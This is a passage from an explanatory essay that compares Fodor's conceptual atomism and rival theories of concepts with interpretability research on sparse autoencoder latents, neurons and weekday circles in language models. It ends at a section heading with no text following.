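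Fodor accepted this partly because he thought that inference is computation on symbols that already have content, so explaining their content by inference would be circular. He also thought that atoms combine in a way that prototypes do not. The words in "pet fish" contribute the properties of being a pet and being a fish, and these properties determine what the phrase applies to, whatever a typical pet fish looks like.

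One problem for the theory is that water and H₂O are the same property, so the two concepts must have the same content. Fodor had to say that something else in the thinker's head makes them different concepts. Another problem is learning, because an atomic concept can't be assembled from simpler ones. Stainton and Viger (2000), reviewing the book, discuss what Fodor called the doorknob problem, which is to explain why people get the concept of a doorknob from experience of doorknobs and not of pickles. Hypothesis testing can't explain this, because people would already need the concept to form a hypothesis about doorknobs. Fodor proposed instead that the mind simply becomes "locked" to the property of being a doorknob. Stainton and Viger doubt that any account of learning could satisfy all the conditions he had set.

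### No parts, or no dependence on other concepts?

Calling a concept an atom can mean that it has no parts or that its content does not depend on other concepts. The second claim implies the first, because a concept with parts depends on those parts. But a concept without parts might still depend on other concepts. Some theorists think "red" is an atom only in the first sense. They hold that it has no parts, but that nobody has the concept of red without accepting the inference from "red" to "coloured", a rule they call a meaning postulate.

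Fodor objected that this leaves nothing to distinguish rules of meaning from general knowledge. If one mind stored "whales are mammals" as a meaning postulate and another stored it as an ordinary fact, it is hard to say how else they would differ.

In 1963, before Fodor became an atomist, he and the linguist Jerrold Katz proposed that word meanings are built from a stock of basic meanings. The meaning of "bachelor", for example, would include the basic meaning *man*. Most ordinary concepts would then depend on their parts, and only the basic meanings would be atoms.

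Interpretability researchers often use "atom" in a sense closer to Katz and Fodor's. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) reports evidence for "atomic features", which are the basic building blocks of activation vectors. A model could have such building blocks even if the content of each depended on the others.

### What would Fodor say the bridge latent is about?

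Fodor's causal account fits the way researchers label latents, because they look mainly at what activates a latent and much less at what the model infers from it. His law that things with property P cause representation R corresponds to sensitivity, which Templeton and colleagues tested least. Specificity matters too, since a latent for bridges in general would also respond to the Golden Gate Bridge. Steering tests what a latent causes, but for Fodor a representation's effects do not determine its content. He could take the steering result as evidence that the model uses the latent, but not that the latent is about the bridge.

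Even if the latent scored high on both sensitivity and specificity, what it represents would still be uncertain. Claude receives only text and images, so the latent might represent the bridge, or it might represent mentions and pictures of the bridge. The results in several languages rule out a particular string of letters, but not mentions and pictures in general. The latent also responds weakly to other landmarks, and if those landmarks are among the causes that determine its content, it represents a loose group of tourist sights. An atomist could say that only strong activations count, but would need a reason that did not already assume the latent is about the bridge.

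### Are latents basic meanings?

The decoder builds each activation vector by adding up latents, which looks more like Katz and Fodor's theory than Fodor's later one. Perhaps, then, a word's meaning is made of the latents active on it, which Grindrod calls the feature composition view. "King" might combine *masculine*, *royal*, *leader* and *head of family*. In the sentence "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the model might start with its usual vector for "lion", remove *ferocious* and *large*, and add *cuddly*.

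This view improves on the old one in some respects. A basic meaning can contribute to a word to a greater or lesser degree instead of being either present or absent, and researchers can look for basic meanings in a huge record of usage without relying on their own intuitions. But as the paper strips example showed, rebuilding vectors from parts does not prove that the parts are meanings, so Grindrod inspects the latents themselves.

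One of Grindrod's examples is the word "growing", from the opening of *Moby-Dick*, where Ishmael describes himself as growing grim. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, only four latents are noticeably active on it:

| Label given by a person | Strength, as a share of the latent's maximum |
|---|---|
| "grow" / "grown" | 45% |
| Words predicting "me", "myself" or "I" (marked with a question mark) | 15% |
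| Word endings with "-ing" | 12% |
| Physical or body-related verbs | 8% |

These latents capture how Ishmael uses the word. The last one fits because he is talking about his mouth, and Grindrod found that its strongest examples were verbs applied to parts of the body, such as eyes fluttering shut. Its automatic label, however, describes it as responding to physical effort. The latents do not break the meaning of "growing" into simpler meanings, because the first one contains nearly all of it and the others mostly describe the word's form and setting.

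Grindrod chose this example because it was unusually clean and so favourable to the feature composition view. Most words activate more latents, some of which are hard to connect with the word's meaning. The example is also limited to a single word in a one-layer model. Grindrod also sampled 25 latents at random from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Their labels included salt, roofing materials, air conditioning, sports injuries, pilot credentials and the keyword "namespace" in computer code. These look like specific topics and patterns rather than components of other meanings. The labels were generated automatically and some may be wrong, as the one for the body-related latent seems to be, so the sample is evidence against the feature composition view but does not refute it.

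Some latents may not be concepts of any kind. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) suggests that some could correspond to whole propositions or to attitudes such as goals. Others may be compounds. A dictionary with tens of millions of latents has far more entries than English has words, so it has room for many compounds, and the sparsity penalty can favour them over the simpler meanings they contain, as the "dogs jump" example shows.

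### What is left when a part is removed?

Even if better autoencoders produce more basic latents, the feature composition view still faces Fodor's residuum problem. Removing *unmarried* from "bachelor" leaves the meaning *man*, but removing *coloured* from "red" leaves no simpler meaning.

The problem goes beyond colours. It is hard to say what could be added to *animal* to make *dog*, or to *furniture* to make *chair*, except being a dog or being a chair. A defender of definitions might point at a sample and say that "red" means "similar in colour to this". But "dog" cannot mean "similar in some respect to this", because the only respect that would work is being a dog. If the definition of "dog" has to include *dog*, its other parts are redundant and the atomist is right.

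"Growing" has a similar problem. Subtracting the "grow" latent leaves something like "an -ing verb about the speaker and a part of the body", which describes a grammatical slot rather than a meaning. The subtraction always produces a vector, whether or not it has a meaning.

Grindrod points out that the problem is worse because latents vary in strength. A latent can be half as strong as usual, but it is unclear what "king" would mean with half as much *royal*. A defender could borrow Templeton and colleagues' suggestion that strength may represent confidence. Half-strength *royal* would then make sense, because it would indicate uncertainty about whether the person is royal. But strength would then measure certainty, not how much *royal* contributes to the meaning of "king", and the problem of removing a part completely would remain. Grindrod does not endorse any solution.

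### Does the flat list make the model's concepts atoms?

After rejecting the feature composition view, Grindrod suggests that the method points towards atomism. Researchers choose how many directions the autoencoder will learn, then label each one separately. The resulting dictionary is flat. It records few if any relations between its entries, and there is no guarantee that any of them are basic. It also avoids the residuum problem, since an entry for "red" need not contain an entry for "coloured".

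The encoder's formula supports part of this comparison. After training, a latent's strength depends only on the activation vector and the latent's own weights and offset, not on which other latents are active. Some later designs are an exception because they keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents. During training, all the latents are trained together to reconstruct the same vectors, so adding latents to a dictionary can change what the others learn to respond to. An atomist can accept this, because how a representation formed is a separate question from what it represents.

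A more serious problem is that the independence comes from the autoencoder and the labelling procedure, which researchers did not design to record relations between latents. A latent for red might always occur with one for colour, or help to produce it in a later layer, and the list of labels would be the same. A flat dictionary therefore shows that researchers can describe a model's concepts one at a time, but not that each concept has its content independently of the others. Grindrod goes on to defend a holistic account of the same models.

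### The strong feature hypothesis

Some researchers have treated the flat dictionary as a description of the model itself. In 2024, Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, named this view the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that models represent everything as directions, which is the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, and that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If both claims were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model. Smith was unsure how many researchers would defend this view outright, but thought that many worked as if it were true. One example was the proposal to make models safe by listing all their features and checking each one.

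The second assumption could fail even if the first were true. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a variable to count the repetitions. The variable has a precise job but does not represent anything in the program's input or output, and its meaning would be hard to work out without the rest of the program. A language model might have directions like this. Smith had also seen latents in small models that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in one kind of sentence, although the examples that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset suggested something more specific. He concluded that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, which is close to the opposite of atomism.

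In a later review of his essay, Smith raised a more basic objection. Saying that a model understands a concept because it activates a feature for it leaves the understanding unexplained, much like saying that a person understands Arabic because a smaller person inside them does. A latent could be labeled "Arabic" whether it detects only the letters or also responds to grammar. To find out what the model understands, researchers have to study how it computes the latent and how it uses the result.

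Fodor could answer that concepts get their content from their causal relations to things in the world, and that thinking consists of computations that use concepts. On this view, the concepts themselves do not understand anything. This answer defends atomism against Smith's objection but not the strong feature hypothesis, because a catalogue of features leaves out the computations.

Smith's original title said only that the hypothesis could be wrong. In the review, he wrote that the title should have said that the hypothesis is wrong, and he stood by his argument that a model can also have knowledge that it does not store in any feature. He thought it more defensible, though still doubtful, that models store information mainly as directions, whether or not people can understand each one.

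## Do the atoms turn out to be there?

If a model builds its activation vectors from a fixed stock of basic features, dictionaries of different sizes and from different training runs should contain many of the same directions. The evidence on this is mixed. Even full agreement would show only that the directions are basic parts of the activation vectors. Atomism also requires each direction to have its content independently of the others, which agreement between dictionaries doesn't test.

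### Splitting and absorption

A small dictionary may have one latent for mathematics where a larger one has separate latents for algebra and geometry. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it can be harmless. For example, in *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B with one latent for tokens beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for those beginning with a capital "L". Both were easy to identify, and a classifier using the pair detected the letter much better than one using a single latent.

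They also found a more troublesome kind of splitting, which they called feature absorption. One latent seemed to detect tokens beginning with "s". Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision (the share of a latent's activations that are correct), was 0.81 out of 1. But it didn't activate on the token "short", and a latent for the word "short" activated instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a probe's direction for "starts with S", where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. That was about a fifth of the main latent's similarity, but the "short" latent activated about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of the probe's direction as the main latent does.

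To check that this mattered to the model, Chanin and colleagues asked it for the first letter of "short" and removed latents one at a time. Removing the "short" latent damaged the answer far more than removing any other. After they took the probe's direction out of that latent, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. So the model used the fact that "short" begins with "s", but the dictionary had put that fact in the wrong latent.

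The cause is the sparsity penalty. Let *s* be the direction for "starts with S" and *t* the direction for whatever else is distinctive about "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The vector for "short" is then *s* + *t*. A dictionary with one latent for each direction would represent "short" with both latents active at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. Suppose instead that the "short" latent has the direction *s* + *t*, and the "starts with S" latent has encoder weights *s* − *t*. The "starts with S" latent still has strength 1 on other words beginning with "s", but on "short" its strength is 1 − 1 = 0. The "short" latent then reconstructs the whole vector perfectly by itself, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ, because only one latent is active and its direction has length √2. Training therefore favours a general latent that stays inactive wherever a more specific latent covers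 the case.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with another, the general latent did not activate in the cases that the specific one covered. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. This may help explain why Tian and colleagues found that latents in larger dictionaries were less sensitive.

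If the latents were the model's concepts, one of them would be the concept of beginning with "s" without being the word "short". The exclusion of "short" is more likely the autoencoder's error, since a probe could detect the ordinary property of beginning with "s". However, absorption is not evidence that models lack basic features, because the autoencoder also misrepresented the basic features that were built into the artificial data.

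### What Matryoshka autoencoders change

Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced a design in 2025 that makes absorption more costly. A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, keeps its latents in a fixed order and has to rebuild each activation vector several times, first with a short initial part of the list and then with longer ones. The loss adds up all the errors:

L = ‖*x* − *x̂*₁‖² + ‖*x* − *x̂*₂‖² + … + sparsity penalty

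Here *x̂*₁ is the reconstruction from the shortest list, *x̂*₂ the one from the next, and so on up to the full dictionary. (Some versions limit the number of active latents instead of using a penalty.)

Suppose the short list includes the latent for "starts with S" but not the one for "short". If the general latent stays off for "short", none of *s* + *t* is reconstructed from the short list, and the squared error is 2. If the latent comes on, the error is 1. Full absorption therefore adds 1 to the error and reduces the penalty by at most λ, so it doesn't lower the total loss unless λ is large. A little absorption still does. Lowering the general latent's strength by a small amount δ adds only δ² to the error and reduces the penalty by nearly λδ, so the latent would be somewhat weak on "short" instead of off.

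Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka dictionaries had less absorption but slightly worse reconstruction. However, the design favours general latents early in the list and specific ones later, so finding that order in a dictionary is weak evidence that the model arranges its features in the same way.

### Moving latents and taking them apart

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether a dictionary could be a complete list of the smallest units. They tested completeness by inserting latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method they called stitching. A latent that improves the reconstruction carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If a latent makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary probably already has a near equivalent, so the same content is counted twice, and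 the new latent can replace the old one instead. They found latents of both kinds, and the first kind shows that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. There could still be a fixed set of features, with small dictionaries containing only some of them.

The other experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that latents are the smallest units. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, which they called a meta-SAE, on the first one's dictionary. It learned to rebuild each latent's direction from a few shared parts. Many latents could be split this way, which should not be possible for a smallest unit. A forum post on the same technique, *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, disputes the popular notion that latents are atomic. According to Chanin and colleagues, the technique split a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "German", "physicist" and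 "starts with E".

These parts do not look like a definition, because beginning with "E" is not part of what people mean by "Einstein", and many German physicists are not Einstein. An atomist could say that the model has an unstructured concept of Einstein and that the latent's direction also carries information about the man and his name. The result is evidence against treating each latent as a smallest unit of the activation vector, but it is only weak evidence about whether the concept of Einstein depends on the concept of a physicist.

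### Do trained dictionaries beat random ones?

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to compare a dictionary with. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activation vectors from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and the right level of sparsity.

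A direction counted as found if a latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all 3,200 directions were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance, roughly what Templeton and colleagues achieved with Claude, but found almost none of the directions. One of the three found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input, found 99.9%. In a more realistic test, with some directions far more common than others, TopK found 43%. The other three designs, including Matryoshka, found 7 to 9%, and almost all the directions they found were among the most common.

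Korznikov and colleagues then used real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They compared normal autoencoders with three versions in which training could not freely change some of the weights. In the first, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, the directions could move, but only while their cosine similarity with those values was at least 0.8. In the third, the encoder's weights stayed random.

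| Measure | Normal training | With random constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (variance explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting labelled concepts with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The small gaps show that a high score on these tests is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. They do not show that the normal dictionaries were random, because each constrained version could still learn a good deal. With a random decoder, for instance, the encoder can still learn to switch a latent on for related texts, which is what an interpretability test measures. And a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to a random one can still have a component of 0.6 along a direction that the model uses.

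### The case for a fixed stock

Peng and colleagues' theory of atomic features could explain much of this disagreement between dictionaries. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of a few vectors, called atoms, from one fixed list, and that the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that, under these assumptions, no other dictionary can rebuild every activation vector exactly with fewer active entries at a time, and any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many.

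Real dictionaries are too small and only approximate. Peng and colleagues prove that they should still find the most common atoms, provided that the sparsity is right and that any atom sometimes occurs without any other. A dictionary with *m* entries will contain a close match for atom *i* if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(*m*)

where pᵢ is the atom's frequency, T(*m*) is the combined frequency of all atoms outside the *m* most common, and C is a constant. As *m* grows, T(*m*) shrinks, so the list of recovered atoms gets longer without losing its earlier members.

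The theory also suggests why compound entries such as "dogs jump" might not displace simpler ones. Peng and colleagues imagine someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree standing alone, that person would have to combine it with a second word meaning "no sidewalk". A vocabulary with separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" is no larger, and it describes the lone tree in one word.

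The theory was tested with TopK autoencoders of between 512 and 131,072 latents, trained on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. One prediction was that latents in a small dictionary would persist in every larger one. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of latents for one model and 69.4% for the other had a matching direction in all five larger dictionaries.

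Another prediction was that dictionaries trained on different texts should overlap. Across pairs of dictionaries trained on five collections of text, 26 to 59% of directions matched. For comparison, Peng and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. Usually about 1% of those directions matched, and never more than 15%.

The third prediction, about splitting, was that if a general latent disappears when a dictionary grows, it should return when the dictionary grows further. They checked latents against known hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species, and on average the two largest dictionaries recovered every level best. As predicted, recovery of "begins with a" fell and then rose as the dictionaries grew. However, the dip vanished when they allowed more active latents in the smaller dictionaries, so splitting may come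 mainly from making latents too sparse. Chanin and colleagues were less hopeful, concluding that changing size and sparsity would not be enough, but they studied the inner layers of language models instead of embeddings.

*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also predicts that dictionaries for different models should share features, and reports evidence of such sharing between two embedding models. If this held widely, the stock of features would be a property of language or the world rather than of one network.

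Peng and colleagues counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would usually be much further apart, but directions that match by this standard could still differ in meaning. Principal component analysis is also a weak baseline, because it forces its directions to be at right angles. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders would be a stronger one. TopK was the only design that did well on their artificial data, so dictionaries of other designs might agree less.

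Still, the two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest. Korznikov and colleagues treat it as a failure that autoencoders find only the most common features, but the atomic theory predicts this. Similarly, autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points can learn substantially different latents, but *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the latents that reappear carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others have little effect and mostly respond to rare strings of characters. In a small model, Pythia-70m, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a single training run to predict which latents will reappear. The best single predictor is how closely other latents crowd around a latent. So there is reasonable evidence for a stable core of common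 features, but much less for a complete set.

### Would these atoms be Fodor's?

Peng and colleagues' building blocks are not necessarily independent concepts in Fodor's sense, because a direction could appear in every dictionary and still get its content from the inferences it supports.

The mathematics of hierarchies makes the gap clear. Suppose that a feature for "coloured", with direction *c*, is active whenever a feature for "red", with direction *r*, is active. If their strengths are α and β, then for any positive number μ:

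α*c* + β*r* = (α + μβ)*c* + β(*r* − μ*c*)

Both sides describe the same vector with the same two features active, but the direction for "red" is *r* on the left and *r* − μ*c* on the right. Peng and colleagues conclude that a dictionary can identify when each feature is active even though the directions are not unique. The vectors don't determine how much of "coloured" is included in "red", which is a version of Fodor's question about what remains of "red" when "coloured" is removed.

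In their largest dictionary for one embedding model, they also found 114,762 pairs in which a latent was nearly always accompanied by a more general one. One chain of these pairs runs from music to jazz to John Coltrane. An inferential-role theorist could say that the link to music is part of the concept of jazz. An atomist could reply that jazz is music, and that a good model's features will reflect this fact whatever determines their content.

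### The return to single neurons

The work on dictionaries began because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret, but in 2026 several groups went back to them. These neurons are in the blocks that transform each token's vector separately, and each active neuron adds its own fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the token's vector. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's activity can be described as sparsely with these neurons as with autoencoder latents. If two such different sets of parts do equally well, researchers cannot use sparsity alone to decide which parts are basic.

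In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of the original examples of neurons with unrelated jobs, the most famous of which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B examined what activates each neuron, treating its positive and negative activations as separate halves. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

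These numbers depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. The auditing tool sometimes reported unrelated jobs for this neuron because it looked only at earlier words and missed that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. Cammarata warns against relying on the exact figures.

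Cammarata thinks many neurons that seem to detect a mixture of things started by detecting one thing and expanded from it during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains why the neuron responds to all three, but the letters and the phrase still differ in meaning, so a neuron that develops this way may not correspond to one concept.

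Cammarata's work on image models is also evidence against the idea that every network has the same features. In smaller versions of one model, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger versions had neurons for specific cars instead. This resembles feature splitting in dictionaries, but it happened in the models themselves, so a sparse autoencoder can't have caused it.

A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, judges neurons mainly by what they do. For neurons in a more recent Qwen model, they traced which earlier neurons drove them and how later ones used their output, then grouped the cases by role. Most neurons had only one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some had several unrelated ones. Their written descriptions of neurons could be used to tell passages that made a neuron fire from random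 text with 95% accuracy. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's specialised sub-networks, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

That last result may not extend to the number of parts a model needs. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Someone could understand all of those neurons and still be far from a short description of what the model is representing. The post does not test Cammarata's 90% estimate.

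Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. They used Anthropic's Jacobian lens to interpret each neuron's vector. A Jacobian records how much each number in a network's output changes when each number at an earlier point changes slightly. The lens averages Jacobians over many token positions to map a layer's vectors to the words they make more likely (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). With this method, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

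This figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates the neuron does not mention "John". The neuron has a single effect but responds to two unrelated subjects, and on Fodor's theory the causes are what matter. An atomist could still say that it represents the name "John" rather than the tool or the author, but the low rate of mixed outputs does not show that this is right.

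## What if a concept is a region or a curve rather than a single direction?

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders or study single neurons look for directions, so they could miss a concept that a model stores in another shape or break it into pieces. Some have tested this by building concepts of known shapes into artificial data and by searching real models for shapes that a single direction can't represent.

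### Concepts as regions

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed in 2000 that concepts are regions of a space in which similar things lie close together. The axes of the space are qualities such as hue, pitch and temperature, and related axes form domains such as colour, shape and taste. *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of an apple. Red is a region in the colour domain, round is one in the shape domain, and sweet is one in the taste domain. The concept of an apple combines one region from each domain with weights for how much each domain matters and the correlations between domains.

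Under what Gärdenfors calls Criterion P, a region must be convex to be a natural category. *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024) explains this as meaning that anything lying between two instances of a concept is also an instance. If two shades are red, so is every shade between them. Gärdenfors's evidence is that people divide up the colour space in this way and that convex regions are relatively easy to learn. The criterion excludes artificial concepts such as "grue", a word philosophers use for things that are green if observed before a certain time and blue if observed later. In a space with axes for colour and time, a point between an early green case and a late blue one can be a late green case, which isn't grue.

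The centre of a convex region is a natural prototype, since it is closer on average to the other members than any other point is. Typicality then falls in every direction from the centre, as it did on Rosch and Mervis's maps. Prototypes can also produce the regions, if each point in the space belongs to the nearest prototype. The points nearer to one prototype than to another all lie on one side of a flat boundary halfway between the two. A prototype's region is where all these sides overlap, and such an overlap is always convex.

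### What each encoder assumes

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every sparse autoencoder's encoder has a built-in assumption about the shape of concepts. A latent's receptive field is the set of activation vectors that switch it on. In a standard ReLU encoder, a latent is on whenever *w*ᵢ · *x* + bᵢ is above zero, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Such a latent can pick out a concept cleanly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. A JumpReLU encoder raises the threshold for switching on, but the boundary is still flat.

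A TopK encoder keeps only the *k* largest sums, so whether a latent is on depends on the other latents' sums. Each latent's receptive field is a set of wedges, which suits concepts that lie at different angles from the origin. But *k* is the same for every input, so the design also assumes that every concept needs the same number of latents.

Hindupur and colleagues tested the first assumption with six clusters of points in a plane, each standing for a concept. The clusters were 60 degrees apart, and their distances from the origin alternated between 1 and 3. The three near clusters therefore lie inside the triangle of the three far ones, so no flat boundary can separate a near cluster from all three far ones. As expected, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents identified a far cluster perfectly, with an F1 score of 1, but never scored above 0.5 on a near one. TopK latents did somewhat poorly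 on both.

The other test used five clusters, which varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK used the same number of latents for each cluster and explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when *k* was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

To avoid both problems, Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder called SpaDE, which compares *x* with a set of learned prototypes *p*ᵢ:

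f(*x*) = sparsemax(−β‖*x* − *p*₁‖², −β‖*x* − *p*₂‖², …)

The closer *x* is to a prototype, the higher that prototype's score. Sparsemax converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and usually sets the weights of distant prototypes to zero. The number β controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. SpaDE scored 1 on both the near and the far cluster, and used more latents for clusters with more dimensions. SpaDE is a form of dictionary learning, but is closer to prototype theory than to atomism, because whether a latent is active depends on how near the other prototypes are to *x*.

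SpaDE also did best in more realistic tests. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, its best latents identified parts of speech perfectly, while those of ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. In the vision model DINOv2, it had the best latents for all ten classes of picture. However, Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that these classes are mutually exclusive. A language model usually has to represent many concepts at once. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that SpaDE explained only about 62% of the variance when trained on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with at least 84% for five more common designs.

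### The circle of weekdays

Some concepts may be better described as curves. Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, distinguishes accounts that treat a concept as a cluster of similar things from accounts that treat it as a function that limits how features can combine. If people's weight depended strictly on their height, for example, everyone would lie on a curve in a graph of the two. Unless the curve was straight, a straight line between two people would pass through combinations of height and weight that nobody has. Interpretability researchers call such a curve, or a curved surface with more dimensions, a manifold.

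The best-studied manifold in language models is a circle of weekdays. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped autoencoder latents with similar directions, then rebuilt activation vectors using one group at a time. The days of the week lay in order around a circle in the vectors rebuilt from one GPT-2 group. Other groups produced circles for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. The researchers also found circles of days and months in Mistral 7B.

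Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no shift or rotation of the axes can split it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude may be reducible, if knowing one barely helps predict the other. A circle is irreducible because, however you rotate the axes, a point's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions. The circle is a counterexample to the claim that every feature has a single direction. But because it lies in a flat plane in activation space, it is consistent with a broader linear hypothesis that allows features to have several dimensions.

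To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as which day is two days from Monday. They then moved the day to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of its activation vector with an average. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation with one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but can't calculate with them. It answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing.

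One reason is that the circle can come from the statistics of text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026), how often two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues prove that this symmetry produces the circle in models that learn word vectors from these co-occurrence frequencies. The circle persisted even without the sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues explain this by a hidden variable that controls which words occur together, which for months could be the time of year. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including one that arranges musical chords in the circle of fifths.

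A model that can do calendar arithmetic may not do it by moving around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 to February. When they transplanted the relevant part of the model's activity from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". The reverse transplant made it answer an ordinary sum with 14, or sometimes 114. The sum was already present at layer 18, but a circle for the answer did not appear reliably until layers 22 to 25. This is compatible with the earlier interventions, because moving August to another place on the circle would change the number the model adds.

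### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

Calling the weekdays a curve suggests that the points between two days also mean something. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted a smooth curve through the average activation for each day in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday moved the model's answer smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday. Steering in a straight line made the probability jump between non-adjacent days, and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any day. Engels and colleagues had also found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as though the circle represented time continuously.

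In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute this interpretation. They steered the same model at layer 2 instead of layer 28, so that most of the network could still process the change. The output hardly changed while the steered activation was near one day, then changed quickly as it moved to the next. They suggest that steering looked smooth at layer 28 because changes there pass almost directly into the output.

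They also looked for anything that might lie between the days on the circle. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Steering equally far along a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but mostly outside that plane.

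As prompts became more ambiguous between two days, the activation moved along one day's radius towards the centre of the circle, rather than around the circle towards the other day. So uncertainty about the day didn't fill the gaps between days either. In ordinary web text, the preceding words mostly shifted all seven days together without rotating them.

On this evidence, the weekdays are closer to seven regions arranged in a circle than to a continuous curve. That fits Gärdenfors's theory quite well, although Gupta and colleagues did not test whether the regions are convex. They caution that low sensitivity to steering may not always indicate a real state of the model, and that weekdays may be a special case because there are only seven. Colour and temperature vary continuously, so models could represent them as curves or surfaces.

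### Covering a curve with small directions

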